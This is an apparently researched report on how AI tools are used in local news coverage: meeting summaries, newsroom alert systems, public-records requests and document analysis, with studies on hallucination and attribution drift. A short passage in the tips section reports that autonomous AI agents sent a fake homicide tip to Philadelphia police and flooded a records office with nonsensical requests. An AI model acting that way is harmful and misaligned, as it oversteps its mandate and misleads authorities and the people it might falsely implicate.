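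The model also missed about a quarter of the issues the assistant had listed, partly because the assistant counted each public comment as a separate issue while the model grouped them. But the model also tended to merge or omit reports from closed sessions and approvals of the consent calendar, a list of supposedly routine items that a council passes in a single vote without discussion. It did the same with a warrant, which is a list of payments for the council to approve. Martin and Venugopal study policy debates, so these omissions hardly matter to them, but accountability reporters need these items because a council spends much of its money through them.

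### Summaries

Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter who teaches at New York University, tested chatbots' summaries with colleagues from NYU, the University of Virginia and MuckRock, a public-records nonprofit. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) gives her results. The team gave transcripts and minutes from Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York, to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro.

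The team used six prompts, three for summaries of about 200 words and three for about 500. At each length, they asked for a summary in one prompt, asked for the key details in plain language in another, and listed questions in the third, such as who spoke and which items the body approved or denied. Because chatbots answer the same request differently each time, the team ran every prompt five times. This produced 120 summaries for each meeting, and at least 360 in all. The team compared them with human-written summaries and judged their accuracy, hallucinations, clarity, consistency and how much of the original information they kept.

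The short summaries from every chatbot except Gemini were better than the human ones, with more facts and almost no hallucinations, and the simplest prompt produced the most accurate results. The long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions, and more hallucinations than the short ones. ChatGPT-4o did best overall, with fewer than 1% of its facts wrong or invented. Writing each long summary took a person three to four hours and a chatbot about a minute. Schellmann recommends using short summaries after a person checks them, and not publishing long ones.

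The comparison for long summaries was somewhat unfair to the chatbots. It counted how many facts from a human summary also appeared in the chatbot's, so a chatbot that chose different but equally important facts would lose points. Two people summarizing the same meeting would also choose some different facts, and Schellmann doesn't report how many. The scoring method is less of an excuse for the chatbots' extra hallucinations.

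Even an excellent short summary of a meeting leaves out nearly everything that was said. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so a three-hour meeting runs to about 27,000 words, and a 200-word summary is less than 1% of that length. Residents can learn from it that the council discussed the budget, but it has little room for the odd remark that would prompt a reporter to follow up.

Companies have since released much stronger models, which may well write better long summaries, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with models from late 2026. Schellmann also tested five tools for finding scientific papers, and they did badly, but that isn't evidence of how well AI tools handle public records.

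Summaries can also mislead without inventing anything. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of models on documents about TikTok, found that they turned attributed claims into general statements, an error known here as attribution drift. Suppose a developer tells the council that his project will create 200 jobs, and the summary states this as fact. A quick check would miss the error because the number is in the transcript. Council meetings offer many chances for this error because, as *NLP for Local Governance Meeting Records* (2026) notes, their records mix formal motions with long debates and public comments.

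### Choosing what matters

In a 2026 study, David Xia and Chris Maury had language models write headlines for Pittsburgh city council meetings. They divided nine meetings into 122 segments, each covering an agenda item, and compared the models' headline for each segment with headlines by a journalist at InformUp, a local outlet. Raters looked at headlines and chose the one they had a stronger opinion about. In the resulting ranking, the models' headlines averaged 3.8 places higher than the journalist's. Of the three highest-ranked topics in each meeting, the best model picked 55.6% and the journalist picked 47.2%.

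This is weak evidence that models have better news judgment. People may have a strong opinion about a dog ban and none about a bond issue that will raise their taxes for twenty years. Xia and Maury didn't score accuracy, so an exaggerated headline could win. They also compared the journalist against a ranking of topics built from headlines that models had written, which gave an advantage to any topic that a model had made sound exciting.

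The best model's lead was also small, at about two of the 27 topics (three from each of nine meetings), and it still missed nearly half of the top ones. Xia and Maury aligned the transcripts with the agenda by hand, so the result doesn't show how a fully automatic system would perform. According to Xia's poster on the project, *LLMs for Extracting Agenda Items from City Council Meetings*, Maury also works with InformUp. The outlet that supplied the human headlines therefore had an interest in whether models could do the job more cheaply. No one appears to have repeated this test, or Schellmann's, with late-2026 models.

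An article from Citizen Portal shows the problem with rewarding strong reactions. A writer at Detroit One Million, a local news site, searched for a woman who regularly scolds the mayor during public comment. The top result was the Citizen Portal article, an automated story with a headline in which a council meeting "erupts" over disrespectful remarks to her. The writer describes the dispute as trivial, but the Pittsburgh raters might have rated such a headline highly.

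### What newsrooms have found

Newsrooms mostly use these tools to find meetings worth looking into, and a reporter then listens to the recording and calls sources. LocalLens, for example, lets journalists search transcripts and summaries of public meetings. MPR News, the newsroom of Minnesota Public Radio, uses it to monitor 250 local governments. An editor there saw in a LocalLens report that the school board in Anoka-Hennepin, near Minneapolis, was considering whether to stop paying for employees' Ozempic and similar drugs. No reporter had attended the meeting. A journalist followed the tip, found the same debate in a district across the state, and wrote a story about the trend.

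That account comes from Pierce's *Building audience trust*, a sponsored article promoting the tool. American Public Media, which has the same parent company as MPR News, bought LocalLens in November 2025 (American Public Media, 2025). The story is real, and MPR News (2026) later cited its finding that premiums in Anoka-Hennepin rose 22% in 2025. It is harder to establish whether the newsroom would have missed the story without the tool.

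Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle and the Houston Chronicle, built its own tool, Assembly. More than 200 small programs check government websites every hour for new recordings. Assembly transcribes them, emails reporters when a chosen keyword comes up, and writes summaries on request. Each line of the transcript links to its moment in the recording, and Hearst tells reporters to check the recording before publishing. O'Rourke reports in *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage* that Assembly transcribed 13,119 hours of meetings and wrote about 1,500 summaries in the year to April 2025. If the meetings averaged three hours, as in California, reporters asked for summaries of no more than about one in three and mostly depended on keywords for the rest.

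A keyword search finds only what a reporter has thought to look for. *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that someone in the room might notice an unexpected item that alerts from a similar tool in Michigan would miss. Still, the Chronicle credits Assembly with dozens of stories. The paper's Online Journalism Awards entry, *San Francisco Chronicle*, lists one about hospital delays that left patients waiting in ambulances at a cost to taxpayers, and another about an apple cannery leaving Sonoma County. It says reporters might otherwise have missed these stories or taken much longer to find them.

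Connecticut Public, a public broadcaster, relies less on keywords. Its monitor transcribes each new meeting that participating towns post on YouTube, and a model picks up to three items that might be news and sends them to reporters, without publishing anything itself. One item came from a finance board meeting that had looked routine but included references to unusual spending, and another from a Hartford council meeting where residents complained about a prominent nonprofit. Two of the broadcaster's most popular stories of the year began this way, according to Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories* (2026). The finance board story is more encouraging because the model apparently caught something that people would likely have missed.

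Other newsrooms have similar arrangements. CalMatters, a nonprofit in Sacramento, runs Digital Democracy, which makes the California legislature's hearings searchable alongside votes and campaign donations. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *New tool combines AI, human judgment to create video highlights* describes how the Illinois Times, a weekly in Springfield with one full-time staff reporter, uses a service called See Gov to make video highlights of council meetings.

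Most of these accounts come from people who built, bought or use the tools, and they describe successes. None gives the number of alerts that led nowhere or stories the tool missed, so they can't show how much reporting time the tools save. They do show that a newsroom with reporters can use a model that is often wrong, because checking a bad tip wastes half an hour and a good one may become a story.

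Errors do more harm when the model's text goes straight to readers. Civic Sunlight's newsletters originally contained no words written by a person. Tom Cochran, one of its founders, puts their accuracy at 90 to 95%. If that means the share of statements that are correct, a newsletter with twenty statements would contain one or two errors on average. After early mistakes, the company partnered with the Midcoast Villager, a Maine newspaper whose reporters now use the summaries to decide what to pursue. The summaries let the paper follow meetings on the small island of North Haven, which it had never had the staff to cover.

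Coastside News, which publishes two papers south of San Francisco, does less checking. It runs Locunity's reports in a section labelled as AI-generated, and before publication a person mostly checks the spelling of names. Of several dozen reports, the publisher knows of one with a substantive error, which combined an arithmetic mistake with a misidentified speaker. But some corrections come from readers who were at the meeting, so in a county where nobody attends, errors could go unnoticed and the reports would seem more accurate than they were. Two directors of Coastside News have invested in Locunity, which the papers disclose.

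The essay on participatory journalism also raises the question of whether officials feel watched when software transcribes a meeting with no audience. Nobody has tested this. The research on newspaper closures suggests that reporting works partly by making officials expect scrutiny. A council that has seen MPR News turn one of its discussions into a statewide story might be more careful, but it might also learn to say less while being recorded.

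### A contract that nobody discusses

Officials can approve an item while saying almost nothing about it. Suppose a town council has fourteen items on its consent calendar, and the ninth is "Amendment No. 3, water-meter services agreement." The mayor asks for a motion to approve the calendar, one member makes it, another seconds it, and all five vote yes. This takes twenty seconds, and nobody mentions the agreement.

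The story is in a memo on page 212 of the documents attached to the agenda. The original contract was worth $180,000, and the town's rules require competing bids for anything above $200,000. Earlier amendments added $95,000 and $140,000, and this one adds $160,000. The town has now committed $575,000, more than three times the original price, without asking any other company for a bid.

Even with a perfect transcript and tools that work as designed, automated coverage can miss a contract that the council approves on its consent calendar without discussion. An alert for the word "contract" won't go off, because nobody said it. A summary will report that the council unanimously approved the consent calendar, which is true but leaves out what was approved. A model asked for the three most newsworthy items will pick from what people talked about, perhaps an argument over parking.

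Matching the vote to the agenda adds the item's title, which looks dull. To give a model the figures, the software has to open the attachments to all fourteen items. The model can then add them up easily, but it also has to know that the bidding limit is $200,000, which is in the town's purchasing code, not in the memo. A developer could tell the model to compare every amendment with the original contract and the bidding limit, but that idea would probably have to come from somebody who has seen this trick before.

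Neither the vote test nor the summary test described above measured this ability. Martin and Venugopal's model worked from transcripts, and Schellmann's chatbots worked from transcripts and minutes. A good system might catch most contracts like this one, and it could read every attachment from every meeting, which few reporters have time to do. But it would have found only a lead, because the town may have needed more meters than it expected, or the council may have lawfully waived the bidding rule two years ago. To find out, someone needs the original contract and the company's invoices, which the town hasn't posted.

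## Obtaining information that officials have not published

The water-meter contract and its invoices are public records, but the town hasn't posted them, so someone has to ask for them. An agent can already do most of the paperwork, including writing and emailing the request, following up on a late reply and drafting an appeal. A person or an organisation still has to hold the right to the records, pay any fee and sue if the town refuses. Agents are less useful for information that isn't in any record, because sources who risk their jobs by talking want to know who will protect them.

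Every state has its own public-records law, which covers its towns, counties and school districts. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only federal agencies. Much of the data on delays and AI-written requests is federal, so it is only a rough guide to how local governments handle requests.

### Who may ask, and for what

Anyone may file a federal records request. Most states also accept requests from anyone, but Virginia limits the right to its own citizens and to news organisations that circulate or broadcast there. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in *McBurney v. Young* (2013). An out-of-state company that ran an automated news site for a Virginia county might therefore need a citizen of the state to file requests on its behalf.

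Submitting a records request is no longer an obstacle for language models. WHRO's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia’s education department* (November 2026) reported that agents from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had filed requests with the department. A spokesperson said the department had seen an influx of "nonsensical or incomplete" communications in recent months, including through its records portal.

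A California law signed in September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may request records. People may still use AI for their own requests if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person." Whether a news company may do the same is less clear, because a corporation counts as a person under the law, but the sentence that permits the use of AI mentions only natural persons.

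The law may have little practical effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) pointed out that no California agency was treating AI systems as people. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, objected that an agency might declare a requester to be an AI and ignore the request. It also feared that the law would deter reporters who use AI to send the same request to many agencies.

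A request has to describe the records well enough for a clerk to find them. For the water meters, it could ask for the original agreement, its three amendments, any council resolution waiving competitive bids, and all invoices since the contract began. If it asked instead for "any and all records concerning water meters," the clerk might have to search every employee's email. An agent can write the more specific request if it has read the agenda memo, which gives the agreement's title and the amendment numbers.

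AI-written records requests are often flawed, according to the people who answer them. An early 2026 survey for the FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) covered 193 current and recent federal records staff. Staff described AI-written requests with no clear scope, odd jargon and legal citations that were almost right. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, warns in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that such requests can be long and repetitive and may cite cases that don't exist, but it tells agencies that the requests are generally still valid.

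These complaints probably make AI-written requests look worse than they are. Half of the federal staff didn't know whether they had received any, and a clear, specific request written by a model would look like one written by a person. No published study seems to have compared how often AI-written and human-written requests succeed.

Staff said the most useful remedy for an overly broad request was to talk to the requester and narrow it. A reporter who mainly wants invoices, for example, might drop a request for emails to get the invoices sooner. An agent could negotiate the same trade by email if someone had told it which documents mattered for the story.

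### Exemptions, fees and delay

Records laws let agencies withhold some material, such as medical files, legal advice, trade secrets and details of active police investigations. The town might release the water-meter contract but black out the price of each meter as the supplier's trade secret. An agent can compare that redaction with the statute and earlier rulings, and draft an objection in minutes. But it can't see the price, and the town can reject the objection.

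A records request can fail because the requester cannot afford the fee. *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes its writer's request for records of how police in Michigan had spent federal security grants. The bill was larger than his organisation's entire budget, so the organisation dropped the request. An AI agent could have asked for a fee waiver or narrowed the request, but someone would still have had to pay any remaining fee.

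Delay is the most common problem. The US Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Marshall, a lawyer who has spent more than a decade litigating records requests for journalists, says many reporters now use FOIA only for books.

State deadlines are shorter, but they can apply only to the agency's decision on whether to release the records. California used to give agencies 10 calendar days to make that decision, plus an extension of up to 14. A law enacted in September 2026 changed both to business days, according to CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026), so the maximum rose from about three and a half weeks to nearly five. Lassen News' *California lawmaker rolls back new public records barriers after fierce opposition* reports that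 the bill's sponsor had also proposed high fees and new grounds for refusal, but removed them after an outcry.

An agent can track fifty records requests and send a reminder whenever an office misses a deadline, which a reporter with three other stories may forget to do. But reminders don't give clerks more time to answer the requests.

### A growing pile of requests

Kyle Rowe, the town clerk of Panton, Vermont, handled records requests along with budgets, vendor payments and tax disputes for a town of 660 people. A company called SmartProcure used to send him about one request a year, then began writing every quarter. Other companies then started sending more specific requests at least monthly. MIT Technology Review reported his experience in an investigation, which Newsroom America summarized in *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026).

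These companies collect purchasing records from thousands of governments and use AI to turn them into sales leads for businesses. SmartProcure and a competitor, Pursuit, each send about 180,000 records requests a year. Another, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day, though it has reason to exaggerate to impress customers. At that rate, it would send roughly 2.5 million requests a year on working days alone, well above the record 1.7 million that all federal agencies combined received last year.

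The growth is easier to verify in individual offices. Ann Arbor, Michigan, received 581 requests in 2021 and 937 in 2025. Chautauqua County, New York, blamed AI when it asked for another $105,982 to hire a paralegal, according to the Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026).

How much of this is due to AI is uncertain. David Cuillier of the University of Florida estimated that at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026 were written partly or wholly by AI, up from almost none before 2025. But in the federal survey, only 46% of staff said they had received any AI-generated requests, and 58% of that group said such requests made up a tenth of the total or less. The department may be unusual, the share may have risen since the survey ended in March, or staff may not recognize many AI-generated requests.

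*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases of AI-driven surges in demand for public services across 11 jurisdictions. Among the 12 services it charts, only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Agencies that blame AI may also be short of staff. Full-time FOIA staff at 25 large federal departments and agencies fell by 16% in a year while backlogs grew by 27%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff, which probably explains more of its 171-day average than chatbots do.

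An automated news network could add little to the national total of records requests and still burden individual clerks. If it filed one request a week in each of the 238 news deserts, it would send about 12,400 a year, or 7% of SmartProcure's volume. But a clerk like Rowe would get 52 a year from that network alone.

Some states have begun to treat records requests differently depending on who sends them. The Indiana Office of the Public Access Counselor's *Overview of Changes to the Access to Public Records Act (APRA)* (2026) explains a state law that took effect in July. Agencies may test whether a requester is human, give priority to Indiana residents and to journalistic requests, and charge up to $25 an hour to search for records when a request is automated or from out of state, so a 40-hour search could cost $1,000. Agencies can't refuse a request merely because it looks automated,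 but they can refuse it if they suspect "data scraping," the automated extraction of data from websites.

One example of a suspicious request in Indiana's guide is for a spreadsheet of every purchase since 2021, with vendors, quantities and prices. A reporter looking for inflated contracts might request the same spreadsheet. The priority for journalism could help a local paper, but only if the requester states a purpose, and a reporter who explains what she is looking for may warn the person she is investigating. Meek and Christensen note in *What to know about changes to Indiana public records law* that Indiana's Supreme Court has warned against making courts assess the purpose of requests, partly because journalists conduct confidential investigations.

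### When the agency refuses

A requester who is refused or gets no answer can usually appeal. In several states, an independent body hears these appeals, so the requester doesn't have to go straight to court. A model can help a good deal with an appeal, since it is mostly a written argument about a statute. Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records expects about 6,000 appeals this year, twice as many as in 2021, though AI may account for only part of the increase.

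If the appeal fails, or the state has no such body, the requester has to sue. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026), Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation says litigation is "really the dividing line" between requests that agencies process and those they don't. Few news organisations can afford to sue, and officials in a small town may know that nobody there can.

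An agent can't be a plaintiff, but a resident can sue without a lawyer and use a model to draft the papers. Schmitz and colleagues cite research that found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share of federal cases in which people represent themselves. A company generally has to hire a lawyer to appear in court, so an automated outlet run as a company can't cut its legal costs this way.

### Do easier requests help residents?

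A resident may never have heard of the records law or know which office keeps invoices. A model can explain both in a few minutes and write the request in correct English. The California committee acknowledged that such tools can be especially valuable to people with disabilities. In a county with no reporter, a few residents with a chatbot might obtain records that nobody has requested for years.

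mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* argues that making requests easier needn't overwhelm agencies if everyone can see the answers. The British charity's website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes requests together with the replies, so the next person who wants the same document can simply read it. An American outlet could do this with every contract it obtained. That would probably help residents more than a private chatbot that helped each of them file the same request.

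Records requests can easily benefit businesses rather than the public. The sales-data companies file them to supply paying customers, and Panton's taxpayers pay their clerk to answer them. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of their costs from commercial requesters. She recommends posting commonly requested records before anyone asks. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can stop most surges in requests, but warn that fees, one of the quickest remedies, also keep out people who can't pay.

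Automated publishers may also use the records they obtain for purposes other than accountability. Metric Media, a partisan network of more than a thousand sites filled with automatically generated articles, has sent thousands of records requests. In 2023 New Mexico reprimanded it for selling voter data it had obtained, though one of its founders said the network's only interest was keeping government accountable.

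### Tips and confidential sources

Someone requesting records needs some idea of what to ask for, and often gets it from another person. Data on how local investigations begin is hard to find, but the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has studied how employers discover staff fraud. In its report *Occupational Fraud 2024*, which covers 1,921 cases worldwide, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, about three times as many as internal audits did. More than half of the tips came from employees. The proportions may differ for newsrooms, but a roads worker who sees the wrong trucks arrive knows something that may never appear in the accounts.

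A model can help people send tips. It could prompt a worried employee for dates and names, and suggest documents that would support the claim, in Spanish and late at night if needed. It would also make false tips easier to produce. In October 2026, Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms*, quoting the New York Times, reported that Anthropic agents acting on their own had sent a fake homicide tip to Philadelphia's police. An outlet that published tips without a person checking them could accuse somebody of a crime that never happened.

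If the roads worker wants to stay anonymous, a reporter can promise not to name him. Most states have shield laws that give her some right to keep that promise when a court demands his name, though the protection varies. There is no federal shield law, and in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury. In 2005 Judith Miller of the New York Times spent 85 days in jail before she testified about a source, who had by then released her from her promise.

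If a worker confides in a chatbot, the company that runs it may store the conversation, and a court can order the company to produce it. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed.

Shield laws generally protect journalists and news organisations. An automated outlet's owner might qualify, but it's much less clear whether a separate AI company holding the logs would. American courts also haven't settled how older privileges apply to AI tools, and the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2026) has noted conflicting rulings.

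A source also needs someone to hold responsible if a promise of anonymity is broken. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging court records about an opposing candidate in return for anonymity. Editors at two newspapers overruled their reporters and named him, and he lost his job the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent him from suing, and he eventually won $200,000. A source betrayed by an automated outlet could perhaps sue its owner too, but he would need to find an owner who could pay damages.

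Leaked documents depend less on trust than spoken accounts do. Newsrooms already use SecureDrop, software that lets people submit files without giving their names, and an automated outlet could run something similar. But publishing a document might still expose the source. If only three people in the roads department received a memo, printing it narrows the search to them. A model might spot the danger if it knew who had received the memo, but a reporter could ask the source before publishing.

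### Interviews

Models can interview people who are willing to talk. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, an AI voice agent interviewed others, and the rest could choose between the two. Human recruiters then made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and those hired were more likely to stay for at least a month. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI.

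Those applicants wanted the interviewer to learn about them, but the chairman who approved the paving contract may not. A reporter has to notice when he avoids a question, for example by replying that the county followed its rules when she asks whether other companies bid.

*NewsInterview* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compared models with journalists, using 40,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. The models were less likely to acknowledge what a source had just said or to move on to a broader question. In simulated interviews, where another model played the source, the interviewing models often failed to recognise whether the source had answered a question and were poor at persuading reluctant sources to say more. Newer models may well do much better, but no one seems to have published a test in which a model questioned real officials who had something to hide.

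### Places without a recording

Many local proceedings leave no recording that a model can use. An eviction court may hear dozens of cases in a morning and keep only a line or two about each, and judges often forbid visitors to record. Someone in the courtroom could notice that most tenants have no lawyer, or that the same landlord's agent wins case after case in two minutes each. Someone at a council meeting could see the owner of a paving company talking to the chairman in the corridor.

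An outlet without reporters could pay a resident to attend hearings, as City Bureau does in Chicago, and use a model to turn the notes into a report. The resident could also approach tenants outside the courthouse. Someone would still have to decide which courtroom was worth paying the resident to cover.

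## Finding leads in public records

If the clerk releases all forty files the reporter requested about the paving contract, someone still has to find the story in them. Models now do much of this reading well. Within minutes, they can locate the right document, extract names and figures, and suggest several leads, and in the most recent test they invented no sources. They are worse at keeping track of who claimed what and at judging which oddity deserves a week of a reporter's time. Journalists at the New York Times discarded most of the leads even in the best-documented success.

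### Three ways to give a model the documents

Suppose the forty files include the contract, five years of payment ledgers, a batch of emails and the roads department's annual reports, which list the miles paved each year.

The simplest method is to let an agent read the raw files one after another. The text accumulates in the model's context window, which holds everything the model can take into account at once. If the ledgers and the annual reports are both in the window, the model may detect that invoices rose while mileage fell, even though nobody asked about mileage.

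This gets expensive because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. It also stops working for larger collections. For example, ten years of council minutes, at two meetings a month and ten pages a meeting, come to 2,400 pages, or more than a million words.

Models also make more mistakes as the window fills. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe a Stanford tool for searching corporate documents that came out in lawsuits, mostly against makers of cigarettes, chemicals and fuel. Without the tool's safeguards, the accuracy of the model's quotations fell from 96% to 61% as they filled the window to a million tokens. In another test, plain Claude Sonnet 5 credited 5.1% of real quotations to the wrong document with a light load of documents and 9.2% with a heavy one. With the safeguards, the rate was about 0.5% under both loads. One safeguard is an ordinary script that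 checks every quotation against the source text before the user sees it. The script doesn't use a model, and a newsroom could copy it cheaply. Akselrad and Proctor were testing a tool they had built themselves.

With retrieval-augmented generation, the agent reads only the passages that a search step finds, so the method suits a reporter who already knows what to ask. A search for "paving costs" would probably return the ledgers, but it might never return the annual reports, which list miles and don't mention costs.

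The newest of the three methods gives the agent an overview of the collection. *FieldGuide* (Hagar, 2026) describes one such system. Before the agent starts, ordinary software extracts the text, groups documents that use similar words into topics and subtopics, and records the people, organisations and sums of money mentioned in them. The agent looks at the list of topics, then opens one, perhaps "roads," to see which documents it contains. It then reads short excerpts from the originals, by default no more than 3,000 characters around a passage. The topic labels only help the agent decide where to look, and it is instructed to base every claim on the documents themselves.

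### A test on Chicago police records

Hagar compared the three methods on 38 documents that the Chicago Police Department had released in response to 18 requests, including incident reports, training materials, emails and purchasing files. The agent ran on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, and did the same five tasks with each method: describe the collection, summarize training materials from Homeland Security, find a report about trespassing, reconstruct a use-of-force incident and propose five leads.

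| Method | Minutes | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy issues | Lead quality (of 5) | Newsworthiness (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw files | 10.1 | 2.12 | 3 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 7.6 | 2.49 | 2 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Map (FieldGuide) | 6.0 | 1.54 | 4 | 2.73 | 2.80 |

Overall, the map was the fastest method and used the fewest tokens, but it used more than raw files on the three simpler tasks. It saved the most tokens on the use-of-force incident and the leads. Retrieval used 44% of its tokens describing the collection, because running one search after another is a poor way to find out what a set of documents contains.

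Hagar checked all fifteen answers against the documents and found nine issues in six of them. Eight were minor, such as a wrong page count or a reference to the wrong page of the right document, and one was moderate. None of the answers cited an invented source or made a central claim without support.

Two of the minor issues look more serious for a reporter. The use-of-force task was to identify the key people in an incident on December 31, 2024. The agent with the map reconstructed the incident correctly but left out the names of the officer involved and the officer's partner. This is minor on Hagar's scale because the answer kept its central substance. But a reporter needs the officer's name to look for earlier complaints, and a reader who saw only the summary wouldn't know that the report included names. The agent had found the right document, so a better search wouldn't have helped.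 Hagar suggests a final check that the answer contains everything the user asked for, which should be easy to add.

The moderate error was in the leads from raw files. The agent treated a partial figure for ammunition purchases as the total, so it substantially understated how many rounds the department had bought. A reporter who opened the purchasing records would probably catch this, but an automated site that published the lead as a story would have printed the wrong number and cited a real document for it.

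Those leads also received the highest ratings. A regular news reader, a journalist and Hagar himself scored all fifteen leads without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether each lead was complete, specific and usable, and whether a general audience would care about it. Neither scale measured accuracy, so an inaccurate lead could still score well.

The raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.38 for quality and 0.22 for newsworthiness, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Each method produced only five leads, in a single run. If two of the five leads from retrieval had scored 4 instead of 1, the gap in quality between retrieval and raw files would have disappeared.

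Still, raw files could plausibly do better, because many good stories depend on two documents that nobody would think to search for together, and an agent that reads widely is more likely to see both. If this is right, a small town should usually use the slower method, since its collections are often small enough to read in full. However, the test ended once the leads were rated, so nobody knows whether any of the fifteen would have held up after a phone call to the police department.

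### Attribution drift

An earlier experiment by Hagar and two colleagues had less encouraging results. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, they collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. About half were news articles, and most of the rest were legal papers. In the summer of 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google product that answers from a user's documents and cites them) five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, though ChatGPT couldn't take 300.

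Of the 40 answers, 30% contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. About two-thirds of the hallucinations were moderate or worse. In one of the worst, ChatGPT described the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

Invented names and numbers were rare. Most errors were either interpretations that the documents didn't support, such as a claim that an article was "written for a general audience," or attribution drift, such as stating a senator's opinion at a hearing about TikTok's dangers as fact.

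Attribution drift, in which a summary presents someone's claim as fact, can hide a lead. Suppose one of the forty files is an email in which the county chairman writes that no other company can handle a job this size. A reporter who read the email would see that the chairman has an interest in the claim and call two other companies. If the model's summary includes the claim but not its source, the claim looks like background and the reporter has no reason to check it. Omitting the source can also create legal trouble when the claim is about a named person.

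The first study found hallucinations in 30% of answers, and the second, a little over a year later, found almost no serious errors. Models probably did improve in that time, but these studies can't show by how much. The first tested consumer chatbots on a political argument full of competing opinions, and the second tested an agent on police paperwork. They also counted different things. Six of the fifteen Chicago answers (40%) contained an issue, but that count includes omissions and wrong page numbers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 30%.

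The more important difference is what each study looked for. Hagar's list of error types for the Chicago test covers fabrications, omissions, bad citations and misdescribed documents, but not attribution drift. An answer that repeated an officer's account of a struggle as established fact might therefore have passed the audit, because the words were in the report and the citation was correct. Each study had only one checker. No one seems to have published a fair comparison, which would run late-2026 models on the TikTok documents and score them by the original method.

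### Documents that mislead

A use-of-force report is the police department's version of what happened, often written by the officer who used the force. Akselrad and Proctor use the term "gullibility problem" for the tendency to take such records at face value. When they gave their tool extracts from more than a hundred issues of Exxon's employee magazines, it reported that the company had taken climate change seriously and treated it as a debated question. Historians have shown that Exxon was by then working to undermine the scientific consensus, so the tool's conclusion was wrong even if every quotation was accurate.

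Officials write many public records knowing that somebody may ask for them later. A memo that explains why the county skipped competitive bidding may be an honest account or a justification someone wrote afterwards. It would help to instruct the model to name the author of every claim and to ask who benefits if the memo is believed. To answer the second question, though, the model may need to know about local relationships, such as the contractor being related to the chairman's wife.

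Connecting records to people is even riskier. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tests models on simulated records for Allentown, Pennsylvania, and its developers know what each simulated resident did. Most models named people whom the records did not implicate. A few of the strongest could match one person across several companies' records, detect a false witness account and decline to answer when there was too little evidence. But even they sometimes treated being near an incident as taking part in it, or a gun licence as evidence of involvement.

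These crimes are simulated, but a model could easily make the same mistake with council contracts. In the paving case, it might present the shared surname as a family tie.

### Small models on a laptop

Some editors won't want to upload a leaked personnel file to an AI company. In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tested models small enough to run on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory, so no document has to leave the newsroom. Their system summarizes the collection and plans five to seven lines of inquiry. For each one, it searches the documents and writes a report with citations. A model then screens the reports and merges those that pass into a final brief. A full run took two to three hours.

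They used two collections. One had 64 articles and reports about AI's effect on the environment. The other had 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland, including permits, legal filings and letters, and was much closer to what a county might release.

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, cited a supporting passage from the documents for 95% of its claims about the environment and 98% of its claims about the golf course. It made the equivalent of one or two minor hallucinations per report. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B did nearly as well on the golf course but badly on the environment, where it often cited facts and documents that it had not found in its search. Hagar and colleagues suspect that it was drawing on its training data, which probably contained a lot about AI and the environment. If so, this problem should be less common with records from a town of 900 residents,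 because the model has presumably been trained on very little about it. Google's Gemma 3 12B couldn't process the golf course collection on that laptop.

Nothing in the system corrected earlier errors, so merging the reports carried them into the final brief. Qwen, which had been reliable until then, also added two severe hallucinations and a false citation while merging its golf course reports. An editor who uses such a system should probably read the separate reports instead of the brief.

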